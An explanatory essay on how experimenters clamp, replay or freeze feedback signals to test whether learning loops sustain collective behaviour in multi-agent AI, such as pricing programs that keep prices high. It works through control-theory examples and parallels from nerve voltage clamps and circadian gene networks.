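# Clamping, freezing and replaying feedback signals to test learning loops in multi-agent AI

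## Feedback loops in groups of learning agents and the ways to cut them

AI agents that learn in a shared environment can settle into collective behaviour that nobody programmed. For example, pricing programs keep prices high, simulated foragers crowd into clusters, and agents that exchange messages come to share a code. A common explanation is a feedback loop, in which what a system does changes a signal that then changes what the system does. To test this explanation, experimenters cut the loop by holding the signal constant, feeding in a recording of it, or stopping one or more agents from learning, and then check whether the behaviour persists. Engineers call a loop closed when it is intact and open when it has been cut, so that the signal no longer depends on what the system does.

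Two firms that sell similar goods may each use a program to set prices. In every period, each program looks up both firms' last prices and picks a new one. Early on, the programs try prices more or less at random and keep a running record of what each choice has earned. After many periods, prices settle well above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) study a simulated market of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* and address a dispute about why prices stay high. Each program may have learned to retaliate, which makes undercutting unprofitable and keeps both prices high. Or the high prices may be left over from experimentation during training, with nothing now holding them in place. Competition authorities have reason to care which explanation is right, because high prices defended by retaliation look like a cartel, while high prices alone may be an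 artefact.

Economists disagree about why pricing programs can learn to charge high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models, reports that some researchers blame too little exploration, others blame the structure of the learning rule, and others find that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it did not charge. In German retail petrol, margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The effect therefore seems to need two programs, but adoption data cannot show whether it came from the way they responded to each other's prices day by day or from the way each had adapted to the other over months.

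### Explaining a behaviour by its effects

The claim that high prices persist because they are profitable explains a behaviour by its consequences. Social scientists call this a functional explanation and have argued about it for decades. In 1968 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defined it as an explanation in which a behaviour's consequences are essential among its causes. The instructor's comments in the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004) use breakfast to show how easily people mistake an ordinary claim about effects for a functional explanation. The claim that children who eat breakfast do better at school is about what breakfast does. It becomes a functional explanation only if doing better at school is part of why the children keep eating breakfast, and anyone who offers that explanation has to say how better marks lead to more breakfasts.

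In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2007) starts from the fact that causes come before their effects, so no single event can happen because of something it later brings about. When a behaviour recurs, though, the effects of one occurrence can be among the causes of the next. A baby first cries because it is in pain. The crying brings its parents, and the baby then cries more than it otherwise would have. Elster names two processes that can create such a loop: reinforcement, in which pleasant consequences lead the same individual to repeat what it did, and selection, in which individuals that behave in a certain way leave more successors. When an AI agent learns from reward, the process is reinforcement.

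Elster objects to explaining a practice by its benefits alone. Anthropologists have credited revenge with keeping populations down and with enforcing norms where no central authority does so. Even if revenge does both, the benefits might be an accident. Elster thinks a feedback mechanism is "indispensable" for showing that they sustain the practice.

Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, return to a stricter test from Elster (1983). An effect F explains a pattern X in a group Z only if X produces F, F benefits Z, the actors did not intend F, the members of Z do not recognise F or its link to X, and F maintains X through a causal loop that passes through Z. Let X be the high price, F the extra profit and Z the pair of pricing programs. The accounts show that X produces F, and profit is what the programs learn to increase. The conditions about intention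 and recognition hardly apply to a table of numbers. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa think Elster was wrong to impose them even on people, since hardly any lasting social pattern is opaque to everyone in it, and a benefit that nobody is allowed to notice is convenient to assert. The remaining condition is the causal loop, and they agree with Elster that most functional explanations have failed to meet it because their proponents postulate the loop without demonstrating it.

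The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought Elster asked too much. One can know that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them feed, he argued, without yet knowing how the usefulness brought the necks about. Evidence can come from comparing parallel cases. A student in the same seminar saw the weak spot in this, which is that such comparisons may pick up a mere correlation. Loop-cutting goes some way towards satisfying both camps. The experimenter need not describe every link, only break the return path on purpose and compare the broken system with the intact one, and because the break is deliberate, no hidden common cause can account for the difference. (The cut may have disturbed something besides the loop. It usually has.)

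### Origin and present maintenance

Proving that a feedback loop exists does not explain how the behaviour began. Elster points out that the baby's first cry was caused by pain. Similarly, the first high price needed some cause other than its own rewards, most likely a random trial. Whether feedback produced the behaviour and whether feedback maintains it now are therefore separate questions.

The process that produced a behaviour may not be the one that maintains it. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa discuss vestigial functions, where a trait persists by inertia after the process that once favoured it has disappeared, like the human appendix. A high price could be vestigial in this sense if the programs learned to charge it because it was profitable, but nothing would now restore it if it were pushed down. Alternatively, a programmer could set the high starting price by hand, and retaliation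 between the programs could then keep it there.

Testing whether feedback still maintains a behaviour is difficult because the behaviour can persist for a while after the feedback stops. Elster describes laboratory animals that learn to press a lever for a reward. When the reward stops, the animals eventually stop pressing, but those rewarded for every press stop sooner than those rewarded after an unpredictable number of presses. Both habits depended on the reward, but an experimenter who looked too soon after cutting it off would conclude that the slower-fading habit did not.

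### The learning loop and the interaction loop

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, built a model small enough to follow step by step. On a ring of 64 patches there are 448 cooperators, which produce a resource, and 192 defectors, which only consume it. An agent observes its own patch and the two beside it and sorts what it observes into one of 729 states. It then stays put or moves left or right. Its policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes, is a private table with one number for each combination of state and action, 2,187 in all. Apart from an occasional random move to explore, the agent takes the action with the highest number. Until its next decision it collects a payoff, larger where the resource is rich and smaller where the patch is crowded. This payoff is its reward, the quantity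 it learns to increase. It then revises the number for the action *a* it took in state *s*:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the agent's new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and γ (0.779 in this model) discounts future rewards. The bracket is the gap between what the choice turned out to be worth and the number in the table. The learning rate α, 0.05 by default, sets the fraction of that gap the agent closes. This method is called Q-learning, and the two pricing programs also use it. A training run is the whole series of updates, here about 80,000 decisions per agent.

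The learning loop is the cycle in which outcomes change the stored policy through this update, the policy changes the agent's actions, and those actions change the outcomes. The loop is slow because each pass changes the table only slightly. It also runs through co-players, the other agents whose actions affect the agent under study. When one pricing program lowers its price, its rival's profit changes, the rival revises its own table, and the first program then faces a rival with a changed policy.

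The interaction loop is fast and needs no learning. When agents on the ring move towards a rich patch, they crowd it and change its resource level, which alters what they and their neighbours observe at the next decision. The loop is even shorter for the pricing programs. Program A's price in one period is part of what program B observes in the next, and the price B then sets is part of what A observes in the period after that.

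Freezing every agent means setting α to zero at the end of the training run, so that the tables stop changing but the agents keep using them. Zhang and Zhao point out that this differs from never having learned. If α is zero from the start, all the entries in a table stay equal and the agent moves at random, whereas a trained agent that is then frozen keeps the preferences stored in its table. The interaction loop also keeps running, because each frozen agent still responds to what the others have just done. For example, a frozen pricing program can cut its price when its rival's last price was lower than usual, which is why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso can look for retaliation with learning switched off.

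In both of these models, the reward comes directly from the simulated world. Language models often get their reward from a reward model, a second trained model that scores their outputs. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the outputs of the agents it scores, they add another branch to the learning loop: the outputs change the reward model's parameters, the new parameters change the scores, and the scores change the policy that produces the next outputs.

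### Five cuts on one diagram

Agent A and its co-player B share an environment. Each agent's policy sends actions to the environment and receives observations from it, and these connections form the interaction loop. The environment also sends rewards to each agent's learning rule, which updates that agent's policy. If there is a reward model, it sits between the environment and the learning rules and is retrained on the agents' outputs.

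| Cut | Arrow that the experimenter cuts | Arrows that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp a signal | The observation or reward arrow that carries the signal; a constant takes its place | All the others, including every update arrow |
| Replay a recording | The same arrow; a recorded sequence takes its place | All the others, including every update arrow |
| Freeze the reward model | The retraining arrow | Scoring, both agents' updates, the whole interaction loop |
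| Freeze the co-players | B's update arrow | B's observations and actions, and everything on A's side |
| Freeze everyone | Every update arrow, and the retraining arrow if there is one | All observation and action arrows |

A clamp is what philosophers of causation call an "arrow-breaking" intervention. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) explains that such an intervention fixes a variable's value regardless of its earlier causes. Suppose the experimenter shows program A a rival price of 1.80 every period, no matter what B charges. A's own price then no longer affects the rival price it sees. But A's price can still affect what B really charges, and therefore A's profit. If A is still learning, that profit keeps changing its table. To cut this route, the experimenter must also clamp the reward, or freeze A.

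Freezing a learner preserves its preferences, while clamping its reward gradually erases them. If R in the Q-learning formula is held at a constant c, the updates continue, and every entry in the table drifts towards c/(1 − γ) as long as the agent keeps exploring. The agent's preferences fade as the entries converge, much as an animal's lever-pressing fades when the food stops.

The value at which a signal is clamped also matters. An obvious choice is the operating point, the signal's typical value before the intervention, but a clamp there still makes the signal steadier than the intact loop did. Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, a device that lets more steam into an engine as it slows and less as it speeds up. The engine's speed still shifts a little with the load, although textbooks say the governor holds it constant. The governor adjusts the steam only in response to changes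 in speed, so an experimenter who held the speed fixed would disable the device under study.

Replay avoids the unnatural steadiness because the recorded signal rises and falls like a live one. But the signal lacks contingency, meaning that it no longer depends on what the receiver has just done. If B's price cuts originally followed A's undercutting, the replayed cuts arrive on the old schedule whether A undercuts or not. An agent that receives a recording from a different subject or episode serves as a yoked control, since its signal has similar statistics to a live one but no link to its own behaviour.

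Freezing the reward model cuts much less of the feedback loop. An agent's scores still depend on its outputs, and the agent still learns from those scores, but the scoring standard no longer changes in response. However, freezing can lead to distribution shift, where a learned component meets situations that differ from those it was trained on, because the agents' outputs keep changing after the reward model is frozen.

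When its co-players are frozen, agent A can still trigger responses from agent B, but B no longer learns from them and becomes a reactive part of A's environment. The result then depends heavily on which version of B the experimenter freezes. In some of Zhang and Zhao's training runs, the defectors have a learning rate of zero from the start, so the cooperators learn among neighbours that move at random. In a separate test after training, they keep one population's trained tables fixed and give it partners with a different training history.

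Freezing every agent isolates the interaction loop. The experimenter can then apply an outside disturbance, such as a forced price cut, and watch whether the frozen policies bring the price back. How strongly they respond depends on the loop gain, the strength with which a small change returns after one trip round the loop. To open the interaction loop as well, the experimenter must also clamp or replay what A observes of B. In the pricing case, a smaller loop still remains because each program also observes its own last price. The experimenter must clamp that too before a high price is simply what A's stored policy produces for a given input.

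## What control theory predicts when a loop is cut

Control engineers can use a short calculation to predict the effect of cutting a simple loop. The calculation shows that the most natural interpretation of a loop-cutting experiment is often wrong.

### A loop with a gain of four

Suppose a group of agents produces an output y, such as an average price, with a baseline of 100. A disturbance d pushes y away from the baseline, and the agents' reactions add a correction u that pushes it back:

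y = 100 + u + d

u = −L(y − 100), with L = 4

L is the loop gain, which is 4 here, so a rise of 1 in y produces a correction of −4. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y − 100 = d/(1 + L), so the closed loop reduces any disturbance to one fifth of its size. With a constant disturbance of 10, y settles at 102 and u at −8.

If the experimenter now clamps u at 0, y rises by 8, to 110. The same jump would occur if there were no loop and the experimenter removed a constant −8 that a programmer had written into the code. The jump shows that the clamp shifted the operating point, but it is not evidence of regulation and does not measure the strength of a loop.

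The experimenter can avoid the shift by clamping u at −8, its usual value, so that y stays at 102. This does not refute the loop either, because there has been no new disturbance for it to correct. If a further disturbance of 5 arrives, y rises by 5, to 107, with u clamped, but only by 1, to 103, with the loop closed. The ratio of the two rises is 1 + L, so the experiment also measures the loop gain.

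A behaviour that persists after a well-matched clamp may therefore still depend on the loop, and the experimenter has to apply a disturbance to find out. Suppose the experimenter freezes two pricing programs and shows program A its rival's usual price in every period. High prices may well continue, but the programs have no occasion to retaliate unless there is a price cut.

The ratio holds for linear loops in general. Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, derives it for a disturbance that passes to the output with a factor of 1 in open loop and 1/(1 + loop gain) in closed loop. Engineers call the second factor the sensitivity. Karl Åström and Richard Murray, in a textbook that includes the chapter *Frequency Domain Analysis*, attach a condition to the comparison: the disturbances must be identical in the two runs. The closed-loop output is then the open-loop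 output passed through the sensitivity, which in the worked example means dividing every deviation by 5. (In a self-reinforcing loop L is negative, and a cut makes the response smaller.)

### Disturbances that vary

Now suppose d fluctuates randomly around 10 with variance σ². When the loop is closed, y fluctuates a fifth as much as d, so its variance is σ²/25. When u is clamped, y fluctuates as much as d, so its variance is σ².

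In the run that supplied the recording, u moved by −0.8 for every unit of disturbance, so the recorded u has a variance of 0.64σ². If the experimenter replays it in a new run with independent disturbances, the recorded corrections arrive at the wrong times and act as an extra disturbance. The variance of y is then σ² + 0.64σ² = 1.64σ². An experimenter who compared only the intact loop with the replay would attribute the whole increase to lost regulation, although 0.64σ² of it comes from the recording. Yoked experiments have the same problem.

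The result changes if the disturbances in the new run are correlated with those in the recording. With correlation ρ, the variance of y is (1.64 − 1.6ρ)σ². At ρ = 0.4 the variance is σ², the same as under a clamp. At ρ = 1 it is 0.04σ², and y matches the closed-loop run in every period, even though the loop is open.

In a simulator, ρ = 1 is easy to produce by accident, because restarting the random number generator from the same seed produces the same disturbances. A replay then reproduces the original behaviour exactly, and the loop seems not to matter. Adding a push that was absent from the recorded run shows that it does, because y rises by 5 instead of 1.

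| Correction u | Average y | Variance of y | Rise in y after a new push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, loop closed | 102 | 0.04σ² | 1 |
| Clamped at 0 | 110 | σ² | 5 |
| Clamped at −8 | 102 | σ² | 5 |
| Replayed from an independent run | 102 | 1.64σ² | 5 |
| Replayed with the same random numbers | 102 | 0.04σ² | 5 |

A deliberate same-seed replay is the best-matched cut available, because it preserves every fluctuation in the live signal until the push. It also exposes programming errors, since any divergence before the push must come from the apparatus. If the replaced agent stops drawing random numbers from a shared generator, every agent after it in the queue receives different ones and the match is lost. Giving each agent a separate generator prevents this.

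Variance alone is a poor guide to whether a loop regulates, because clamping u can lower the variance of y even when the loop resists lasting disturbances. The figures above assume that the correction acts before the disturbance changes. If it arrives one period late and L is 0.5, the loop still reduces a lasting disturbance to two thirds of its size, but it doubles one that changes sign every period, because each correction adds to the next disturbance. If d is independent from one period to the next, the variance of y is 1.33σ² with the loop closed and σ² with u clamped.

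Engineers call a general form of this trade-off the waterbed effect. In a broad class of loops, suppressing disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. Åström and Murray give the example of the X-29, an experimental aircraft that is unstable without active control. To suppress disturbances slower than 3 radians per second, its control system had to amplify those between 3 and 40 radians per second by a factor of about 1.75. An experimenter who tests a group of agents with one-period shocks might therefore find no regulation, or even amplification, in a loop that would have cancelled most of a longer disturbance.

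The loop also passes observation errors into the output. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows that the fraction of a disturbance that reaches the output and the fraction of measurement noise that reaches it add up to 1, ignoring sign. With L = 4, the loop lets through a fifth of each disturbance and four fifths of each error the agents make in observing y. If the variance of the errors is more than 1.5 times that of the disturbances, y varies less with the loop cut.

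*The response clamp* (Wallach, 2013) describes an experiment by Wallach and Marom in which people's responses to a stimulus fluctuated much less when earlier responses influenced later stimuli than in the usual open-loop design. The two researchers suggested that the well-known trial-to-trial variability comes from the unnatural open-loop design and not from noise inside the subject. But a loop that opposes deviations shrinks fluctuations from any source, including internal noise, so the smaller variance cannot show where the variability came from.

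### Loading, saturation and instability

In the worked example a cut changes only u, but in real systems it usually has other effects too, and engineers warn about many that can cause problems.

Loading is the effect that one part of a system has on the part that drives it. In a circuit, an amplifier has to supply current to whatever comes next. Cutting the wire between them removes that load and changes the amplifier's output voltage, apart from any effect of losing the feedback. To account for this, *Loop-Based and Device-Based Algorithms for Stability Analysis of Linear Analog Circuits* (Tian, Visvanathan and colleagues, 2001) keeps an equivalent load on the broken end in its calculations.

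Biologists meet the same problem in cells. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists loading, competition for shared resources and effects on cell growth among the reasons a genetic module behaves differently when connected to others. A review, *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems*, describes test-tube experiments by Jiang and colleagues on a signalling module that is extremely sensitive in isolation. A downstream load made the module less sensitive and, under some conditions, faster to respond. A biologist who studied the module without its load would therefore overestimate its sensitivity and, under those conditions, underestimate its speed.

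Loading does not occur when software agents only pass information, since program A can read program B's price without changing it, but it does occur when the signal is also a stock that agents use up. On Zhang and Zhao's ring of foragers, for example, agents both observe and deplete the resource on a patch. Clamping the resource itself would give them a patch that never runs out. An experimenter can avoid this by clamping only what the agents observe and letting the real resource run down.

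Saturation occurs when a part reaches the limit of what it can do. Suppose u cannot go below −10. With d = 10, the closed loop settles at u = −8, so the limit has no effect. The further disturbance of 5 would take u to −12, but u stops at −10 and y rises by 3 instead of 1. Dividing the clamped rise of 5 by 3 and subtracting 1 gives an apparent loop gain of 0.67 instead of 4. A disturbance of 2.5 would have stayed within the limit and given the right answer. Pricing programs that choose from a fixed list of prices have such limits at both ends of the list, so a very deep forced price cut may leave a rival with no lower price to respond with.

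A cut can also leave some of the feedback intact. Tian and colleagues point out that engineers usually assess stability with single-loop theory, although every physical circuit contains several loops at the frequencies that matter. Their loop-based method requires a "critical wire" whose removal breaks every loop. The two pricing programs have no such wire, because each also observes its own last price. On the ring, where every agent affects the patches its neighbours observe, the experimenter would have to cut hundreds of connections at once.

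Some systems are unstable without feedback. Åström and Murray analyse an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a moving pivot, with a controller that reacts to the rod's angle and how fast it is changing. In their units, the rod stays up if the controller's gain exceeds 0.5 and falls if it is lower. Cutting the loop shows that the feedback was necessary, but leaves no steady state to study.

The well-matched clamp also fails when the system is unstable. If deviations in y grow by 20 per cent per period when nothing corrects them, a clamp that is wrong by 0.1 leads to a deviation of about 9.5 after 25 periods. The behaviour collapses without any deliberate disturbance, and it collapses sooner if the experimenter set the clamp less accurately. Same-seed replay postpones the collapse only while the two runs agree to the last digit.

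Weakening a loop can affect a system differently from cutting it. Lowering the gain usually makes a system more stable, but Åström and Murray describe loops that are stable at high gain and become unstable when the gain falls. Engineers call this conditional stability and first observed it in feedback amplifiers. Freezing some of the agents in a group can lower the loop gain without bringing it to zero. If the group starts oscillating after a partial freeze, the cause might be conditional stability, and the oscillation would then be little evidence of how the group behaves with the loop fully open.

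### Measuring a loop without opening it

Engineers often avoid cutting the loop, and *Considerations for Measuring Loop Gain in Power Supplies* (Xie, 2018) explains why. Measuring a power supply with its loop open would mean applying a signal on one side of the gap and measuring what arrives on the other. The amplifier in the loop has a very high gain at low frequencies, so a tiny error in the voltage applied to its input would produce an enormous error at the output and could destroy the device.

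In 1975 the electrical engineer R. David Middlebrook published a way round this. The experimenter leaves the loop closed, inserts a small test signal at one point and compares the signal on either side of that point. In the worked example, the experimenter adds c = 1 to the agents' correction on its way to the output, so the output receives the correction plus c. Once the loop has settled, this sum has changed by 0.2 and the agents' correction by −0.8. The loop gain is the ratio of the sizes of these changes, 0.8/0.2 = 4. The output has moved by only 0.2, so the operating point has barely changed.

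The test signal must be large enough to measure but small enough not to saturate the system. A strong loop suppresses the signal along with every other disturbance. Xie gives the example of a loop gain of 1,000, where only about a thousandth of the injected voltage remains on one side of the injection point. If the instrument can detect 5 microvolts, the experimenter must inject at least 5 millivolts. When Xie tested a voltage regulator with a weak signal, the measured loop gain at low frequencies was far too small. A stronger signal corrected this but saturated the regulator at high frequencies, so the gain seemed to drop there. Xie then used a large signal at low frequencies and a small one at high frequencies. Someone testing a group of agents faces the same trade-off, though they can often average over many simulated runs instead of using a larger signal.

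Loading also affects this measurement, which is accurate only if the part before the injection point can drive the part after it with almost no loss. By Xie's formula, a true loop gain of 4 would be measured as 4.5 if the electrical impedance looking back from the point were a tenth of the impedance looking forward. Middlebrook's full method removes this error by combining two measurements, one with an injected voltage and one with an injected current.

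Injection yields the gain of the whole loop. To find out how each part responds, engineers use closed-loop identification, which means fitting a model of the parts to data recorded while the loop runs. Simply fitting a line through the recorded values of u and y gives a badly wrong answer in the worked example. Raising u by 1 raises y by 1. But if only d varies, every recorded point satisfies u = −4(y − 100), so in the records y falls by 0.25 whenever u rises by 1. The fitted slope of −0.25 has the wrong size and the wrong sign, because it describes the inverse of the agents' reaction rule instead of the effect of their reactions. The textbook *Adaptive Control* derives the general result that, when noise is large compared with any outside signal, the estimated model of the process approaches the inverse of the controller with a minus sign.

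An analyst can recover the true effect of u on y by adding an outside test signal and using only the part of u and y that varies with it. With a random signal c added to the correction, u varies as 0.2c − 0.8d and y as 0.2c + 0.2d. The part that varies with c is 0.2c in both, and the ratio of 1 is the true effect. Fitting a line to all of u and y would still be misleading. If c has four times the variance of d, the slope is exactly zero, as though u had no effect. Statisticians call c an instrumental variable. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses the same method for linear systems with memory. The method works because the experimenter generates c, so c cannot depend on the noise, whereas the feedback part of the input does.

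The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear systems, and learning agents are seldom linear. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits neural networks to a closed loop's response to an outside signal. This makes the bias from feedback much smaller, but the method converges on the right answer as data accumulate only if the system is linear. For a group of AI agents, a test signal is therefore better than passive records but does not guarantee the right answer.

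Without an outside signal, contradictory accounts of the loop may fit even unlimited data. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, shows this for a system with a one-period memory. Suppose, for illustration, that records show y's deviation from its baseline halving every period. One account is that nine tenths of the deviation would persist without the agents' correction, which removes four tenths and leaves half. Another is that the correction has no effect and the deviation halves unaided. Both accounts fit the data perfectly as long as the agents keep following the same reaction rule.

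Pelckmans gives two ways to solve this problem, an outside signal or a reaction rule that switches between settings during the experiment. If the agents react half as strongly, seven tenths of a deviation should survive each period under the first account, and still half under the second. A cut is the extreme case, with the reaction set to zero, and the fractions should then be nine tenths and a half. So an experimenter who fears the side effects of a full cut can learn a good deal by weakening the reaction instead, as long as the system stays stable.

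Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström showed in *Identification of processes in closed loop* that estimates from closed-loop data can be as accurate as those from open-loop data, and that the best experiment may require feedback. In groups with many connections, the difficulty is deciding where to inject outside signals. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) gives an example in which noise affects two parts of a network together, and the analyst can separate all the links only by adding signals at both. Two agents that respond to the same market news pose a similar problem, because their prices would move together even if neither reacted to the other.

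A clamp can also measure a hidden disturbance if the experimenter holds the output steady instead of the correction. To keep y at exactly 100 in the worked example, the apparatus must continually set u to −d, so a recording of u gives the disturbance with its sign reversed. Wallach applies this idea to nerve cells. His controller adjusts the strength of a stimulus so that a cell responds half the time, and the required strength tracks the cell's changing threshold.

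### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of causation call an intervention with these side effects "fat-handed", meaning that it changes several arrows in the causal diagram, whereas a "surgical" intervention changes only one.

Clamping u at 0 in the worked example is surgical because it removes the influence of y on u and leaves the influence of u and d on y intact. The jump to 110 comes from the value of the clamp, and even a surgical cut is a poor test of regulation if the value is badly chosen. Removing an amplifier's load along with its feedback is fat-handed. In AI experiments, researchers often make a fat-handed change by switching trained agents to a test mode that stops both learning and random exploration. If the collective behaviour then changes, the loss of either could be responsible.

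A fat-handed cut can distort the measured loop gain without visible sign. Suppose the apparatus that clamps u at −8 also shields the group from half of every new disturbance. The push of 5 then raises y by only 2.5. Dividing this by the rise of 1 in the untouched system gives 1 + L = 2.5, so the experimenter reports a loop gain of 1.5 instead of 4.

A sham cut catches this error. The experimenter inserts the apparatus but passes the live signal through it, much as surgeons in a trial may make an incision without performing the operation. In the sham run, y rises by 0.5 instead of 1, so the apparatus does something besides cutting the loop. The sham run is the right baseline for the cut. Dividing the cut run's rise of 2.5 by the sham run's 0.5 gives 5, which corresponds to the correct loop gain of 4. Middlebrook's method has a sham built in, because setting the injected signals to zero leaves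 the loop undisturbed, as Tian and colleagues note.

In software, a sham cut means sending the live prices or messages through the code that will later replace them. It is easy to run and catches ordinary faults, such as code that passes the signal on one period late. In the worked example, that delay would make every deviation come back four times as large with the opposite sign. But a sham cut cannot detect problems caused by the substitute signal itself, such as a constant price the agents never saw in training, because the agents still receive the live signal.

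Reconnecting the loop tests whether the cut did lasting damage. After a clamp at 0 has moved y from 102 to 110, the experimenter restores the live correction and checks whether y returns to 102. If it does, the cut caused the shift without permanent harm, and a coincidental slow drift is unlikely to explain it. If y stays at 110, the cut may have broken something, or the system may have more than one resting point.

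Some controllers also need time to recover after a cut. A controller that adds up past errors keeps adding them while its output is disconnected, so when the loop closes again it overreacts until the accumulated error clears. Engineers call this windup. Similarly, agents that keep learning during a cut carry the changes in their policies into the re-closed loop, so the experiment then tests a changed group. In a simulator, the experimenter can save every agent's policy before the cut, then re-close the loop once with the saved policies and once with the current ones. If y recovers only with the saved policies, what the agents learned during the cut is keeping it at 110.

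## Holding a signal at a constant value

### The voltage clamp

A nerve cell fires through a self-reinforcing loop. When the voltage across its membrane moves far enough from the resting level, channels let in sodium ions, and their charge moves the voltage further. *A Calculus of Purpose*, an article on robust gene networks, uses this loop to illustrate bistability, in which a system tends to end up in one of two stable states. A large shift in voltage grows into a full discharge, while a small one dies away. The loop makes it hard to measure how the ion current depends on the voltage, because the current changes the voltage during the measurement.

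The voltage clamp solves this problem by holding the voltage constant. George Marmont began developing it in Kenneth Cole's laboratory just after the Second World War, according to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*. *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon* (1952) describes the version that Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz used on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They pushed two fine silver wires 20 to 30 millimetres down the inside of the fibre. One wire measured the voltage. An amplifier compared the reading with the chosen level and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. The voltage followed the chosen level to within 1 to 2 per cent, with a lag of about a microsecond.

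A voltage clamp therefore breaks the cell's own feedback loop by adding an artificial one, which has to be faster and stronger. The experimenter measures the current that the amplifier supplies. After a brief initial surge, this current matches the flow of ions, because none of it charges the membrane while the voltage is constant. When the experimenters stepped the voltage into the range where the cell would normally fire, the current flowed briefly inwards and then outwards. Hodgkin and Huxley told a Royal Society discussion meeting that, without the amplifier, the inward current would have changed the voltage about as fast as it changes at the start of a normal nerve impulse. The clamp thus blocked the effect of current on voltage but not the effect of voltage on current, and the measured current showed how strong the blocked effect would have been.

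The artificial loop also introduces errors. On a visit to Cole's laboratory in 1948, Hodgkin noticed that the recorded current started late, and he and Huxley suspected slow electronics. A small resistance between the electrodes and the membrane also makes the true voltage differ from the intended one in proportion to the current, so the clamp is least accurate when the cell is most active. Hodgkin and colleagues sometimes corrected for this by feeding back a signal proportional to the current. Full correction needed a setting of about 0.7, but they used 0.6 because the circuit was liable to oscillate. Beyond full correction, the feedback would have become self-reinforcing and probably destroyed the membrane.

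Modern clamps still have this problem. In *Resolving Artifacts in Voltage‐Clamp Experiments with Computational Modeling*, Lei, Clark and colleagues (2025) simulated the clamp's circuit together with heart muscle cells. The membrane reached the intended voltage up to about 3 milliseconds late, which matters for the fast sodium current. They also found that averaging recordings can bias the measured relation between current and voltage by as much as some reported disease mutations change it.

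In software, an experimenter can clamp an agent's observation exactly by overwriting a number, without a second feedback loop. Holding the underlying quantity steady, such as the average price in a simulated market, requires a controller, for instance one that adjusts a subsidy until the price returns to its target. The subsidy would also change the profits from which the agents learn. Neuroscientists work on this harder problem. In *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform*, Newman, Zeller-Townson and colleagues (2013) propose feedback control of whole-network quantities, such as the firing rate, to separate quantities that influence one another.

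### Clamping a gene network

Mammalian cells keep time through genes that activate and inhibit one another in a cycle of about 24 hours. These genes form several overlapping loops. In *Feedback Loops of the Mammalian Circadian Clock Constitute Repressilator* (2016), Pett, Korenčič and colleagues used clamps to find out which loops drive the rhythm. Their model has five genes, each representing a group with similar functions, and 17 regulatory links, seven activating and ten inhibiting. They fitted it to measurements from mouse liver and adrenal gland.

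To clamp a gene, Pett and colleagues held its level constant at its mean in the intact model. Deleting the gene would have removed the mean as well as the variation. Bmal1, for example, activates other genes, so if deleting it stopped the rhythm, the cause might be the missing activation rather than the missing rise and fall in Bmal1. With Bmal1 clamped at its mean, the other genes still receive a typical amount of activation. The clock kept running in about 90 per cent of the parameter settings they tried, usually with a period near 24 hours, and laboratory experiments have also found rhythms at constant Bmal1 levels. Clamping Dbp had similarly little effect, but clamping Rev-erb-α, Per2 or Cry1 stopped the rhythm at the model's standard settings.

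Clamping a gene's activity at its mean can test whether the gene helps produce a rhythm, because a clamped gene cannot pass on the variation that makes up the rhythm. A steady price has little variation to block, so testing its feedback loop would also require an added disturbance.

A clamped gene sends a constant signal to all its targets. Cry1 inhibits both Per2 and itself, so clamping the gene cannot show which effect mattered. To clamp a single link, Pett and colleagues fixed the level of Cry1 only in the equation for Per2, and let Cry1 and its other targets vary as before. The equivalent in a market would be to give one pricing program a constant price for a rival while the other programs receive the real one.

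Each of the 17 links can be live or clamped, which gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 configurations. Pett and colleagues simulated all of them, and 14,125, about 11 per cent, still oscillated. Each link is live in half of all configurations, so a link that doesn't affect the rhythm should also be live in about half of the oscillating ones. Most links were, but three were live in almost all of them: Per2 inhibits Rev-erb-α, Rev-erb-α inhibits Cry1, and Cry1 inhibits Per2. Biologists call such a ring of three inhibitions a repressilator. The ring still oscillated with every other link clamped, though with a longer period.

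The other 14 links also affect whether a configuration oscillates. All three links of the ring are live in 2¹⁴ = 16,384 configurations, but only 14,125 configurations oscillate in total, so at least 2,259 configurations with the complete ring do not oscillate. In these, live signals from the other links prevent an oscillation that constant signals would have allowed.

Clamping one link at a time can hide a loop's role if another loop can take over. If either of two loops can sustain the rhythm, clamping either one alone won't stop it, and the experimenter may conclude that neither matters unless both are clamped together. If the rhythm needs both loops, clamping either one stops it. Pett, Kondoff and colleagues (2018), in *Co-existing feedback loops generate tissue-specific circadian rhythms*, clamped links in combination to tell these arrangements apart. They fitted the five-gene model to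 data from ten mouse tissues and analysed 420 fitted versions. In more than 70 per cent of them, a combination of loops generated the rhythm.

The ring of three inhibitions was common in the liver versions but rare in those for the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain region that contains the body's main clock. Even among the liver versions, those that relied on different loops matched the measurements about equally well, so the records of normal behaviour did not identify the mechanism. Each clamp result applies to one fitted version of the model, and the tissue itself may work differently.

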